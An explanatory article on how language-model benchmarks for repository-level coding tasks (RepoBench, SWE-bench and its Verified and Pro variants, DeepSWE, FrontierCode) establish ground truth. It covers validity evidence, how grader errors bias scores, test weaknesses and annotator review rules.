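# Evaluating Language Models on Repository-Level Software Tasks: Ground Truth, Annotator Agreement and Evidence Citation

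## What a score on a repository task is meant to measure

Repository-level evaluation tests language models on software work that draws on a whole project, whereas earlier coding tests required only one short, self-contained function. A benchmark consists of a collection of tasks, a way of grading the model's output, and a headline score, usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers, buyers and forecasters treat them as measures of how well the model does software engineering. Whether that is justified depends largely on how people decided which outputs were correct.

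### Repositories, agents and graders

A repository holds all the files of a software project together with their history, which developers record in commits. GitHub, the site that hosts many of the projects these benchmarks use, defines a commit as an individual change to a file or set of files, saved under a unique ID. The ID also identifies the state of every file just after the change, so benchmark builders use a commit to freeze a project at one moment. For evaluation, the relevant meaning of "commit" is this fixed state of the files.

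An issue is a reported problem or request, with its own discussion thread. A pull request is a code change that a contributor submits for review. If the maintainers (the people who look after the project) accept it, they merge it into the main code. The lines it adds and removes are called a patch. Most projects also keep automatic tests, which are small programs that run a piece of the code and compare the result with an expected one. A test for a date parser might give it "31 February" and check that it reports an error.

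The model usually works on a repository as an agent, searching, opening files, running commands and reading the results over many steps. The software that supplies the tools for this is the agent harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks, records each attempt and adds up the grades. The article also points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a model and an agent harness together.

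Graders can be code (mostly tests), other language models, or people. Tests are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can fail a valid solution that takes an unexpected form. A language model used as a grader, called an LLM judge, can handle free text, but its verdicts vary between runs and need checking against human ones. Human experts are the usual standard for judging the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

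### Completing code, resolving issues, answering questions

In a completion task, the model receives an unfinished file and has to supply the code that comes next. It is a repository task if the missing code depends on other files, for instance on the name and arguments of a function defined elsewhere. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) cites RepoBench as a benchmark of repository-level autocompletion. The ground truth, or the outcome the benchmark treats as correct, is the code that the developer actually wrote.

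In issue resolution, a more demanding task, the agent receives the text of an issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and returns a patch. Tests hidden from the agent then determine whether the patch counts as a solution. SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark of this type. According to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), an agent must find the relevant code, see how the parts are organised and reused, and understand the setting in which the issue arises before it can write a patch. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *RepoProbe* that issues often contain error logs, file names and stack traces (the list of function calls that led to a crash), so a model can go straight to the suspicious file without understanding much else.

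In repository question answering, the model gets a repository and a plain-language question about how it works, and returns a written explanation without changing the code. Nothing is run to check the answer. As Yang and colleagues put it, "there is no single executable signal", and correctness depends on several facts that may sit in different places. An answer can get three of them right, leave out a fourth and invent a fifth, so a person or a model has to read it and decide how much credit it deserves.

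### Validity and reliability

A score is valid to the extent that evidence supports reading it as a measure of the intended ability, and reliable to the extent that repeated or independent measurements give the same result. If an agent attempts the same hundred issues five times and solves 61, 62, 61, 60 and 62 of them, the score is reliable. More runs would not show whether it is also valid as a measure of the ability to maintain software.

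In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and recorded how often the agent submitted a patch and how often the patch passed the tests. GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs and passed in 44% of them. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of its patches failed. The five patches for each of these tasks were also far more alike than patches for unrelated tasks. Some of that similarity is expected, because patches for the same task share file names and vocabulary, but the repeated failures are evident without this comparison. An operator who took consistency as a sign of competence would have trusted the agent on tasks it failed every time.

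Poor reliability does limit how valid a score can be, because a score that varies widely from run to run cannot track anything closely.

Benchmark papers have often omitted evidence of validity and measures of uncertainty. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers, published between 2018 and 2024, that introduced language-model benchmarks. About 53% offered some evidence of construct validity, which is how well a test measures an abstract ability (a construct) that can't be observed directly. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

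### Four kinds of evidence

Psychologists and education researchers debated this question long before language models existed. They once used different types of validity for different types of test. Shepard (2016) describes how these gave way to a single concept, which the joint testing standards of three American professional bodies define as how far "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. On this view, validity applies to a particular interpretation of a benchmark's score, which can have more or less support, and not to the benchmark itself. The old types of validity are now names for kinds of evidence.

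Content validity is the extent to which the tasks cover the whole ability being measured. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues from 12 Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. A high score is evidence about fixing issues in similar Python projects. It is weak evidence about Java, and weaker still about designing a system or reviewing a colleague's code, because no task involves either. In *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) criticise grading by a single reference solution on the same grounds. Developers constantly choose between acceptable designs, and a grader that recognises only one doesn't measure that part of the job.

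Convergent validity is agreement between measures of the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of several benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, whose scores should show some convergence. Mehta's two indicators for software tasks, submit rate and solve rate, do not converge. If both measured the ability to fix bugs, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. But Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted patches least often of the four models (70% of runs) and still solved more than GPT-5 (50% against 44%). Submit rate mostly reflects a model's readiness to hand something in.

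A score should also not depend on things it isn't meant to measure, a property called discriminant validity. Leaderboards commonly attribute results to a model. Gorinova and colleagues list nine entries from the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that all run Claude Opus 4.6 in different agent harnesses. The scores range from 58.0% to 79.8%. Because the model is the same, this variation must come from something else, and readers can't see it when a score is reported under the model's name alone.

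The grading method can also affect a score. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and, for those on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, examined what makes two benchmarks rank models similarly. Sharing an LLM-judge format strongly predicted similarity (a coefficient of 0.526), while sharing a concept did not (−0.058). These were single-turn tests without agentic exploration, so the size of the effect may not carry over to repository tasks. But repository question answering relies on LLM judges more than most fields do, and two such benchmarks could agree because their judges have similar biases.

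Predictive validity is the extent to which a score forecasts an outcome that people care about, such as whether a project would take the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by AI agents without knowing their source. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing patches, after adjusting for noise in the reviews. To make that adjustment, METR also showed the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had merged, of which they accepted only 68%, and expressed the agents' results as a share of that baseline. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do, because the newest model dated from late 2025 and the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually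 revise their work in response to comments. The results are evidence against assuming that a model with a score of 60% would resolve 60% of real issues to a maintainer's satisfaction, but they do little to undermine the benchmark's use for comparing models.

### What nine current benchmarks set out to measure

All of this assumes that someone has named the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) checked whether benchmark authors do this. In October 2026 they took the nine coding benchmarks from the reports that accompanied three frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. These included DeepSWE, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas (the one that includes questions about a codebase).

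One of the researchers read the publication that introduced each benchmark to identify the construct it was meant to measure, with some help from LLM-based analysis. Only the publications for DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual stated the construct explicitly. For six other benchmarks, the researcher inferred a label from how the publication presented the tasks. For example, the researcher labeled SWE-bench Pro's construct "software development capability" based on a sentence about the complexity and diversity of real-world software development. The ninth benchmark, FrontierSWE, was excluded because its introductory blog post contained too little information. The inferred labels rest on one person's reading, and the paper describes them as interpretations that do not show that the benchmarks' authors had defined or validated these constructs.

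Seven of the eight remaining benchmarks report a pass rate, the share of solutions that meet the acceptance criteria. Vibe Code Bench instead uses an automated browser to test workflows in the web applications that models build, and averages the share of workflows that succeed. A few benchmarks report other measures alongside the pass rate, such as FrontierCode's weighted score over a rubric (a list of grading criteria). That score falls to zero if the patch fails any blocking item. The researchers could examine the task data for seven benchmarks, two of which recorded how difficult each task was.

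A pass rate is a good summary of how often an agent completed tasks like these. It is a weaker measure of "software engineering capability", because an agent that can implement a change that passes tests may not be able to understand requirements, design an architecture or maintain a system for years. Berndt and colleagues identified potential threats to validity "without establishing that any benchmark is invalid". They also did not audit how each benchmark's makers had validated it, so evidence missing from their tables may exist elsewhere.

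### How grading errors move a score

Even with a well-chosen construct and representative tasks, the grader will make mistakes. It can accept a wrong output (false acceptance) or reject a correct one (false rejection), and the effect on the score can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

Let t be the true success rate, the share of outputs that really are correct. Let a be the false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect outputs that the grader passes, and b the false rejection rate, the share of correct outputs that it fails. Correct outputs make up t of the total, and the grader passes 1 − b of them. Incorrect outputs make up 1 − t, and the grader passes a of those. Adding the two:

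observed rate = t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a

If t is a system's true success rate, a is the share of wrong outputs the grader accepts, and b is the share of correct outputs it rejects, the error in the score is (1 − t)a − tb. Accepted wrong outputs raise the score and rejected correct ones lower it, so the direction of the bias depends on how good the system is. The two effects cancel at t = a/(a + b). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through a judge with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, which produces scores that are too high for systems whose true rate is below 0.75 and too low for those above it.

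The formula also rearranges to a + t(1 − a − b). If the grader makes errors at the same rates for every system, and a + b is less than 1, a better system still gets a higher expected score. The gaps shrink but the order survives. This is the usual defence of an imperfect grader, and it holds only as long as the error rates really are the same. Here they differ:

| System | t | a | b | Correct and accepted | Incorrect and accepted | Observed rate |
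|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.480 | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.495 | 0.045 | 0.54 |

System A is actually five points better but scores four points lower. Adding more tasks or runs would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

Two systems could have different error rates. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that tests from a pull request check one specific change and can be too strict for other solutions. A system that solves problems in its own way will therefore get more false rejections than one that writes what the developers wrote. LLM judges are known to favor long, fluent answers, which would raise *a* for a system that writes them.

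Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data, though on exam questions rather than code. On the biology part of MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One LLM judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, because that judge was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

If a and b are known, the formula can be rearranged to t = (observed rate − a)/(1 − a − b), which gives 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B. But someone must estimate a and b separately for each system, from a sample with trustworthy human labels. Applying A's error rates to B gives a "corrected" figure of 0.65 for B, which makes its false lead bigger. Fiedler saw the same effect in the biology comparison, where a correction with shared error rates widened the 12.7-point deficit to 33 points.

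### Four files and one timeout

The correction needs trustworthy labels, and for repository questions these can be hard to get even from careful experts. Take an invented project and the question "What timeout applies when the caller passes none?" (A timeout is how long a program waits for a reply before giving up.) Four files bear on it:

| File | What it contains | Timeout it points to |
|---|---|---|
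| client.py | Falls back to settings.timeout when the caller gives no value | None by itself |
| settings.py | Reads the environment variable HTTP_TIMEOUT, with a default of 30 | 30 seconds, if nobody has set the variable |
| production.env | Ships with the project and sets HTTP_TIMEOUT to 10 | 10 seconds, where this file is in force |
| README | Gives the timeout as 60 | 60 seconds |

An environment variable is a named value set outside a program that the program reads when it starts, so the same code can behave differently on a laptop and on a server.

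Suppose a model answers "30 seconds". That is correct for a developer who downloads the project and runs it without any configuration, but wrong for an engineer who wants to know why a production request failed after ten seconds, and she could lose an afternoon because of it. A grader who relies on the README would also mark it wrong, but for a bad reason, since nothing in the code produces the README's figure of 60. A grader who has traced the whole chain might expect "30 unless HTTP_TIMEOUT is set, and the production file sets it to 10". By that standard, "30 seconds" is true under a condition it doesn't mention, and it is unclear whether to score it as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

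Anthropic's test of a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Here two experts could read every line accurately and still disagree, because the question doesn't specify the environment. Specifying it would resolve most of the disagreement. Benchmark builders who use questions as developers asked them will often find that the environment is missing.

The choice of label affects the error rates. Suppose the benchmark stores "30 seconds" as its reference answer, but the people who asked meant the production service. An agent that stops reading at settings.py passes, while a more careful agent that goes on to read production.env and answers "10 seconds" fails.

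## Ground truth taken from a project's history: RepoBench and SWE-bench

Benchmark builders can take the right answers from a project's history instead of asking experts for them. Developers have already written the code and fixed many of the issues that users reported, so a benchmark can hide their work and have a model redo it. RepoBench hides single lines and compares the model's text with the developer's, while SWE-bench hides whole fixes and runs tests on the model's version. Both score thousands of outputs without anyone reading them. The errors from comparing text are mostly rejections of correct code, whereas tests sometimes reject correct code and sometimes accept incorrect code.

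### RepoBench: predicting the developer's next line

Liu, Xu and McAuley (2023) built *RepoBench* to test code completion where the missing line depends on another file. Their test tasks come from 1,075 Python and 594 Java repositories that appeared on GitHub between February and August 2023. They chose those dates so the code would be newer than The Stack, a large public collection of code used for training models.

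A program extracts the tasks by reading the import statements in each file, which name the functions and classes that the file borrows from elsewhere in the project. It then finds the lines that use a borrowed name and the code in the other file that defines that name. Each task hides one of these lines, which becomes the correct answer. The defining code becomes the "gold snippet", which the benchmark treats as the best context for predicting the line.

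In its hardest setting, RepoBench hides the first line in a file that uses a name imported from another file, so the model has no earlier use to copy. In an easier setting, it hides a later use. It also hides some lines that use nothing from other files, to check that adding code from those files doesn't make ordinary predictions worse.

RepoBench has three tasks built from this material:

- In the retrieval task, a system sees the code just before the hidden line and a set of candidate snippets from the file's imports. It has to pick out the gold snippet from five to nine candidates in the easy version and from ten or more in the hard one. The score is the share of cases in which the gold snippet is among the system's top one, three or five choices.
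- In the completion task, a model receives the imported snippets, the import statements and up to 30 preceding lines, and writes the next line.
- The combined task requires both steps. The system must choose from at least ten snippets, in a project with too much code for the models of the time to read at once, and then predict the line.

The completion task depends on other files, but less than its design suggests. In a pilot, Liu and colleagues gave Codex, an early OpenAI code model, only the preceding lines, and it reproduced 7.3% of the first-use Python lines exactly. Adding the import statements, which are in the same file as the hidden line, raised this to 22.3%. Adding snippets from other files as well brought a smaller gain, to 28.4%.

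The gold snippet, which is the code where a name is defined, is less reliable as ground truth. In the combined task, Codex reproduced 30.6% of first-use Python lines when given the gold snippet alone, and 32.1% when given a larger set of snippets chosen by the retrieval model UniXcoder. That set could include the gold snippet, which may therefore still have helped, but other snippets evidently helped too. The completion model StarCoder did slightly better with the gold snippet alone (32.3%) than with the retrieved set (31.4%). Whether the definition is the most useful context seems to depend on the completion model, but a retrieval system gets no credit for choosing another snippet that would have helped.

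### An equivalent line that scores zero

RepoBench grades the predicted line by exact match and edit similarity. Exact match is 1 if the line is the same as the developer's and 0 otherwise. Edit similarity gives partial credit for resemblance and is commonly calculated as 1 − d/m, where d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one line into the other, and m is the length of the longer line.

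Suppose one file in a shop's software defines a function `add_tax(price, rate)`, and another file imports it. The developer's next line has 28 characters:

| Predicted line | What it does | Exact match | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total = add_tax(price, rate)` | The developer's own line | 1 | 100% |
| `total = add_tax(price, rate=rate)` | Exactly the same, with the second argument named | 0 | 85% |
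| `total = add_tax(price, date)` | Passes a date where the tax rate belongs | 0 | 96% |

The second line adds five characters, which gives an edit similarity of 1 − 5/33, or about 0.85. The third changes one character, which gives 1 − 1/28, or about 0.96. Exact match gives the equivalent line and the broken one the same score, and edit similarity gives the broken one a higher score. RepoBench keeps only the first line of the output that isn't a comment, so a model that spreads the same call over two lines fails because of layout alone.

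An exact match with the developer's line is good evidence that the model's line is right, unless the developer made a mistake, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. A model that reproduces 30% of lines exactly has therefore written at least about 30% correctly, and RepoBench doesn't measure how many of the other lines are also correct. That number could differ between models, since a model that writes in the most common style will match developers more often than an equally able model that writes in a different style.

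Later users have added other measures. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports the original two along with CodeBLEU, which also compares the structure of the code. But CodeBLEU still measures resemblance to one stored line. Checking whether two different pieces of code do the same thing usually requires running them.

### How SWE-bench turns a pull request into a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, used the tests that developers had written alongside their own fixes. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a linked issue, and that changed at least one test file. This left 11,407 candidates. From each one they took four things:

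- The issue text, including comments posted before the first commit of the pull request. The cut-off is there to keep discussion of the solution out of the task.
- The base commit, which is the state of the repository just before the fix.
- The gold patch, which consists of the pull request's changes to ordinary files.
- The test patch, which consists of its changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path.

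Jimenez and colleagues then ran the tests twice, first on the base commit with the new tests added, and again after applying the gold patch. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second are called fail-to-pass tests, and they should show whether a patch fixes the issue. Tests that passed both times are called pass-to-pass tests, and they should show whether the patch breaks anything. The researchers discarded a candidate if the project wouldn't install or run, or if the candidate had no fail-to-pass test.

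SWE-bench also discarded tasks in which the first run produced errors about missing names. Such an error suggests that the tests call a function that only the gold patch creates. An agent could write a correct fix and still fail because it didn't use the developers' name for that function. After all the filtering, 2,294 tasks remained, about 2.5% of the original pull requests.

To grade an agent's patch, the harness applies it to the base commit together with the test patch and runs the same test files. The issue counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and there is no partial credit.

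A case from Sphinx, a documentation generator, shows the method working well. The issue was about a heading that came out wrong when a certain setting was on. A model edited the right function but wrote the change as if the setting were always on. One of the tests ran with the setting off and failed.

An issue enters SWE-bench only if somebody changed the tests while fixing it, so problems that are hard to test are probably underrepresented. The tasks are also spread unevenly across projects, with 850 of the 2,294 coming from Django, a framework for building websites.

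### From "all tests pass" to "the issue is resolved"

A pass shows only that a patch satisfied some tests, so concluding that the issue is resolved requires four assumptions. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found real patches that violate the first three.

1. The issue text settles what a fix has to do. In one issue from Matplotlib, a plotting library, saving a figure crashed because one of its parts, the canvas, couldn't be saved. An agent's patch left the canvas empty when the figure was loaded again, which is a common way to handle the problem. The developers' patch kept the canvas available. The issue doesn't say whether anyone needs the canvas after loading, so neither the agent nor a grader can tell from it whether the agent's patch is good enough.

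2. The fail-to-pass tests check everything the issue asks for. About 60% of SWE-bench tasks have only one such test. In an issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a function crashed when the user set a parameter to a fraction between 0 and 1. An agent's patch passed the tests, but the function still crashed for some fractions, with a different error.

3. The pass-to-pass tests cover everything the patch could break. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. One Django issue involved encoding session data in an older format. An agent's patch passed, although it produced data that was incompatible with Django's existing decoder for that format. Django had a test that would have caught this, but it was in a file that SWE-bench didn't run.

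4. The result of a test depends only on the code. Some tests are flaky, which means that they pass or fail at random. The computing environment can also be at fault. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* notes that environments for these projects are sometimes hard to set up reliably, and that tests can then fail whatever the agent has written.

Treating a failed test as an unresolved issue also assumes that the tests check nothing beyond what the issue asks for. Tests written for one particular fix often check more, and the filter for missing names removes only the most obvious cases. A test can still require the exact wording of an error message that the issue never mentions.

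A model that saw the fix in training may resolve the issue without working out the solution, so even a correct verdict on the patch doesn't establish what the agent can do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives growing contamination of this kind as a reason for abandoning that benchmark.

### How many passing patches are wrong

Wang and colleagues also estimated how often wrong patches pass. Three agents had produced 877 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks people had already checked. The researchers first ran every test in each project on these patches, and the extra tests caught 68 of them, or 7.8%. They excluded tests of coding style from this count and reran the relevant tests 20 times with the gold patch to rule out flaky ones. The benchmark's failure to run every test is easy to fix, since the tests already exist.

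Developers' own tests have gaps too, so the researchers built a tool called PatchDiff to look for errors that none of them catch. It relies on the fact that a wrong patch must behave differently from a correct one somewhere. The tool works in three steps:

1. It records which functions lead to the patched code when the project's tests run. From those that the tests call directly, it selects up to ten, preferring the ones closest to the change.
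2. It gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches, the surrounding code and examples of how the tests reach the function. The model's job is to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It gets ten attempts per function and two rounds of repairs.
3. It runs each new test 20 times with each patch. The test survives if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

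PatchDiff exposed a faulty patch for an issue in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation turned off, SymPy failed to create an ordinary point and reported that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. An agent instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, and its patch passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff generated a test that tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the developers' version correctly rejected and the agent's version allowed.

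PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Two correct patches can behave differently in a case that nobody specified, so one of the researchers examined a sample of 77 of the 260 by hand, consulting a colleague about unclear ones. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. For the other 51, they could not tell from the issue or the repository which behaviour was right.

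If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are incorrect. Another 23 failed the full set of developer tests but were not flagged by PatchDiff. Together, these make up about 97 of the 877 passing patches (11%). Wang and colleagues estimate that this inflates the agents' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average (6.2 in the paper's abstract).

Given the paper's margin of error for its sample, the 11% could be anywhere from about 8% to 14%. If all 51 undecided patches were wrong, it would be about 31%. PatchDiff also used a small model and examined at most ten functions per patch, so it must have missed some errors. Overall, 11% looks more likely to be too low than too high.

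This figure is also a share of the patches that passed, whereas the false acceptance rate used for correcting scores is the share of wrong outputs that pass. The three agents made 1,500 attempts, and 623 failed. If all 623 were wrong, there were 720 wrong outputs, and the tests accepted 97 of them, or about 13%. If some of the 623 were correct, the rate is higher.

The effect on comparisons between the three agents was modest:

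| Agent | Reported score | After running all developer tests | Without any patch that PatchDiff flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| Learn-by-interact | 60.2% | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |

The agents rank in the same order in every column, but Learn-by-interact's lead over OpenHands falls from 7.2 points to 2.2 in the last one. That column is the strictest because it discards many patches that may be correct. Agents on leaderboards are often less than five points apart, and gaps of that size could be an effect of the grading.

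Other researchers have tried to strengthen the tests themselves. UTBoost adds test cases to SWE-bench tasks. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens the tests adversarially, by looking for ways wrong patches can pass them, and it too concludes that the original tests inflate success rates.

### SWE-bench Pro and the Datacurve audit

Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro is a larger successor, with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, of which 731 are public. Like SWE-bench, it takes tasks from project histories and grades solutions with tests. The main complaint about it is that the tests reject correct solutions. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `parseRpmQfLine`, which isn't mentioned in the task description, so an agent that wrote the same logic inline failed.

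In May 2026 the data company Datacurve published an audit of these graders together with its own benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. An LLM judge then decided whether each patch solved the problem. By the judge's verdicts, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve's own summary gives 8% and 25% for SWE-bench Pro.

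The overall error rate depends on what these percentages are shares of. The news site Noqta writes that the tests misgraded roughly a third of attempts, which is the sum of the two percentages. Adding them is correct only if both are shares of all attempts. On VentureBeat's wording, the first is a share of the wrong solutions and the second a share of the correct ones, so the overall error rate would be between 8.5% and 24%. Datacurve's summary gives no denominators. For an agent with a reported score of 50%, the true success rate would be about 61% on VentureBeat's reading and 65.5% on Noqta's, so the benchmark would understate the agent's ability on either reading.

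Noqta reports 789 graded attempts on SWE-bench Pro, but they come from only 30 tasks. The effective sample is smaller than 789 because a single overly strict test can wrongly reject every good attempt at its task. If the false rejections all came from seven of the 30 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark would run from roughly 10% to 42%.

The judge may also be unreliable, and any mistake it makes counts against the tests. It disagreed with DeepSWE's tests only about 1% of the time, so its verdicts can't have been random. But it may have been less accurate on SWE-bench Pro, where vaguer task descriptions leave more room for interpretation. Datacurve also had an interest in the result, because it was launching a competing benchmark.

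A separate audit by OpenAI, which used human engineers as well as models, supports the general finding. It estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken, with overly strict tests among the main faults. Because this is a share of tasks, it can't confirm the 24% error rate for verdicts.

DeepSWE is meant to avoid these problems by not using project history. Epoch AI describes 113 tasks, written from scratch for 91 open-source repositories and never submitted to the projects. Each has a hand-written grading program that checks observable behaviour, so it shouldn't matter how an agent names or arranges its code. The drawback is that project history provides no evidence that the answer is correct. SWE-bench keeps a task only if the gold patch passes the tests, whereas the writers of a new task have to check this themselves. *Auditing DeepSWE*, an outside review, raises the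 case of a reference solution that fails its own grading program, but doesn't establish whether the solution or the program is at fault.

### Code that a maintainer would merge

A patch can resolve an issue and still be unwelcome. For example, most maintainers would send back a patch that fixes a bug and passes all the tests but also reformats 40 unrelated files.

Jimenez and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that tests alone can't guarantee reliable performance, because generated code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than human code. The models they studied tended to write basic Python and ignore the project's existing helper functions. Models have improved a lot since then, but tests of behaviour are no better at detecting such faults. METR's finding that maintainers would merge only about half of the test-passing patches suggests that the gap was still large for agents from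 2024 and 2025.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, aims to grade changes by whether a maintainer would merge them. Berndt and colleagues describe version 1.1, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and defined the grading criteria. Automated tests and other programmatic checks do part of the grading, and an LLM judge does the rest. The criteria include the quality of the tests that the agent writes, whether it keeps to the scope of the task, and whether it follows the conventions of the codebase. Cognition released version 2.0, which has the same aim, in October 2026.

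This is closer to what a software team wants to know, but the ground truth is harder to establish. A project's history contains the maintainers' decision on only one patch, the gold patch, so someone has to predict what they would have decided about any other. Even maintainers are not very consistent. Those in METR's study rejected many human patches that their projects had merged. Writing the criteria down in advance should reduce the variation, but the results then depend heavily on how well an LLM judge applies them. Outsiders can't easily check this because FrontierCode's tasks are not public.

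### The case for tests

The best argument for test-based grading is practical. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by September 2025. With 500 tasks each, that comes to 66,500 verdicts. By comparison, METR's four maintainers reviewed 296 patches. Nobody is going to pay for 66,500 expert reviews, and the reviewers would not all apply the same standard anyway. Tests apply the same standard to every entry and need only some computing time, and anyone who doubts a verdict can run them again.

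Outsiders can also inspect tests for errors. Wang and colleagues could measure SWE-bench's errors because the tests, the gold patches and the agents' patches were all available. DeepSWE's grading programs are part of its public dataset on Harbor, a platform for running such benchmarks, so outsiders can check them for faults too. A verdict from an LLM judge or a maintainer is harder to examine, because a reader who disagrees with it can't trace it to a specific line that is wrong.

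Errors in tests are also easier to repair. Anyone who finds a wrong patch that passes can add a test that catches it and regrade every stored patch. Wang and colleagues propose doing this routinely with the tests that PatchDiff generates, so that the benchmark improves as people use it. A manual review covers only one patch, so even a slightly different patch needs a new review.

However, a test that separates an agent's patch from the gold patch checks for what the developers' version happens to do, even in cases the issue doesn't mention. About two-thirds of the patches that Wang and colleagues examined by hand involved such cases. Adding tests for them would reject agents for failing to guess an unstated preference, which is the complaint about SWE-bench Pro. Benchmark builders who want to test such behaviour also need to state the requirement in the task description.

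## How people checked SWE-bench's tasks, and what they missed

OpenAI tried to remove SWE-bench's unfair tasks by having software developers review each one. It released 500 of the tasks that passed as SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies used as the standard coding benchmark for the next eighteen months. In February 2026 OpenAI had engineers re-examine the tasks that one of its models often failed. They found serious faults in most of these tasks, even though three reviewers had already passed each one.

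### The questions the 2024 reviewers answered

OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench's 2,294. OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled 50 tasks, and each developer had to pass a test based on these before joining. The developers didn't need to know the projects already, but they were given time to get to know the code. Three developers reviewed each task separately, for a total of 5,097 reviews, or about 55 per developer.

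OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* set out the steps. The reviewer first opened the original pull request and got to know it. Next came the issue text, without the discussion below it, because an agent wouldn't see that either. The reviewer judged whether an experienced engineer could attempt a solution from this text alone, then studied the gold patch and the new tests and judged whether every reasonable solution would pass. Both judgements used a scale from 0 to 3:

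| Label | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution has to do | They cover every possible solution |
| 1 | There are gaps, but a sensible reading exists | They cover most correct solutions but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | It is vague, and a successful solution could mean several things | They may fail some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | They are too narrow or too broad, or check something other than the issue |

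Reviewers had to justify each of these labels in at least 100 characters. They also estimated how long the fix would take, reported any other major problem, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

The instructions include a scikit-learn task as an example of a bad one, with a score of 2 for its issue text and 3 for its tests. A user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` argument and asked whether they were missing something. The developers decided to phase out the argument, so the tests require a warning in the exact words they chose while discussing the pull request. An agent that sees only the user's question has almost no chance of producing that wording.

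Both questions are about whether a task is fair to a correct solution. Nobody asked the reviewers whether the tests would catch a wrong one, although they could mention it under other problems. The review therefore targeted false rejections, so it is unsurprising that Wang and colleagues later found wrong patches passing on the Verified set.

### When the worst label wins

For each question, OpenAI kept the highest of the three labels. It removed a task if the label kept for either question was 2 or more, or if a reviewer had reported another major problem, so one reviewer's objection was enough. Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue, 61.1% had tests that might fail valid solutions, and 68.3% were removed in total. From the roughly 539 that remained, OpenAI took as many as it could of those that looked likely to take more than an hour, then picked the rest at random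 to reach 500.

The effect of removing a task when any of three reviewers objects depends on how accurate each reviewer is. Suppose each reviewer notices a real flaw 70% of the time and objects to a sound task 20% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The rule would then keep only 0.3³ = 2.7% of flawed tasks, those where all three reviewers miss the flaw, but it would also keep only 0.8³ = 51.2% of sound tasks.

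| Objections needed to remove a task | Flawed tasks that stay in | Sound tasks thrown out |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 2.7% | 48.8% |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 10.4% |
| All three | 65.7% | 0.8% |

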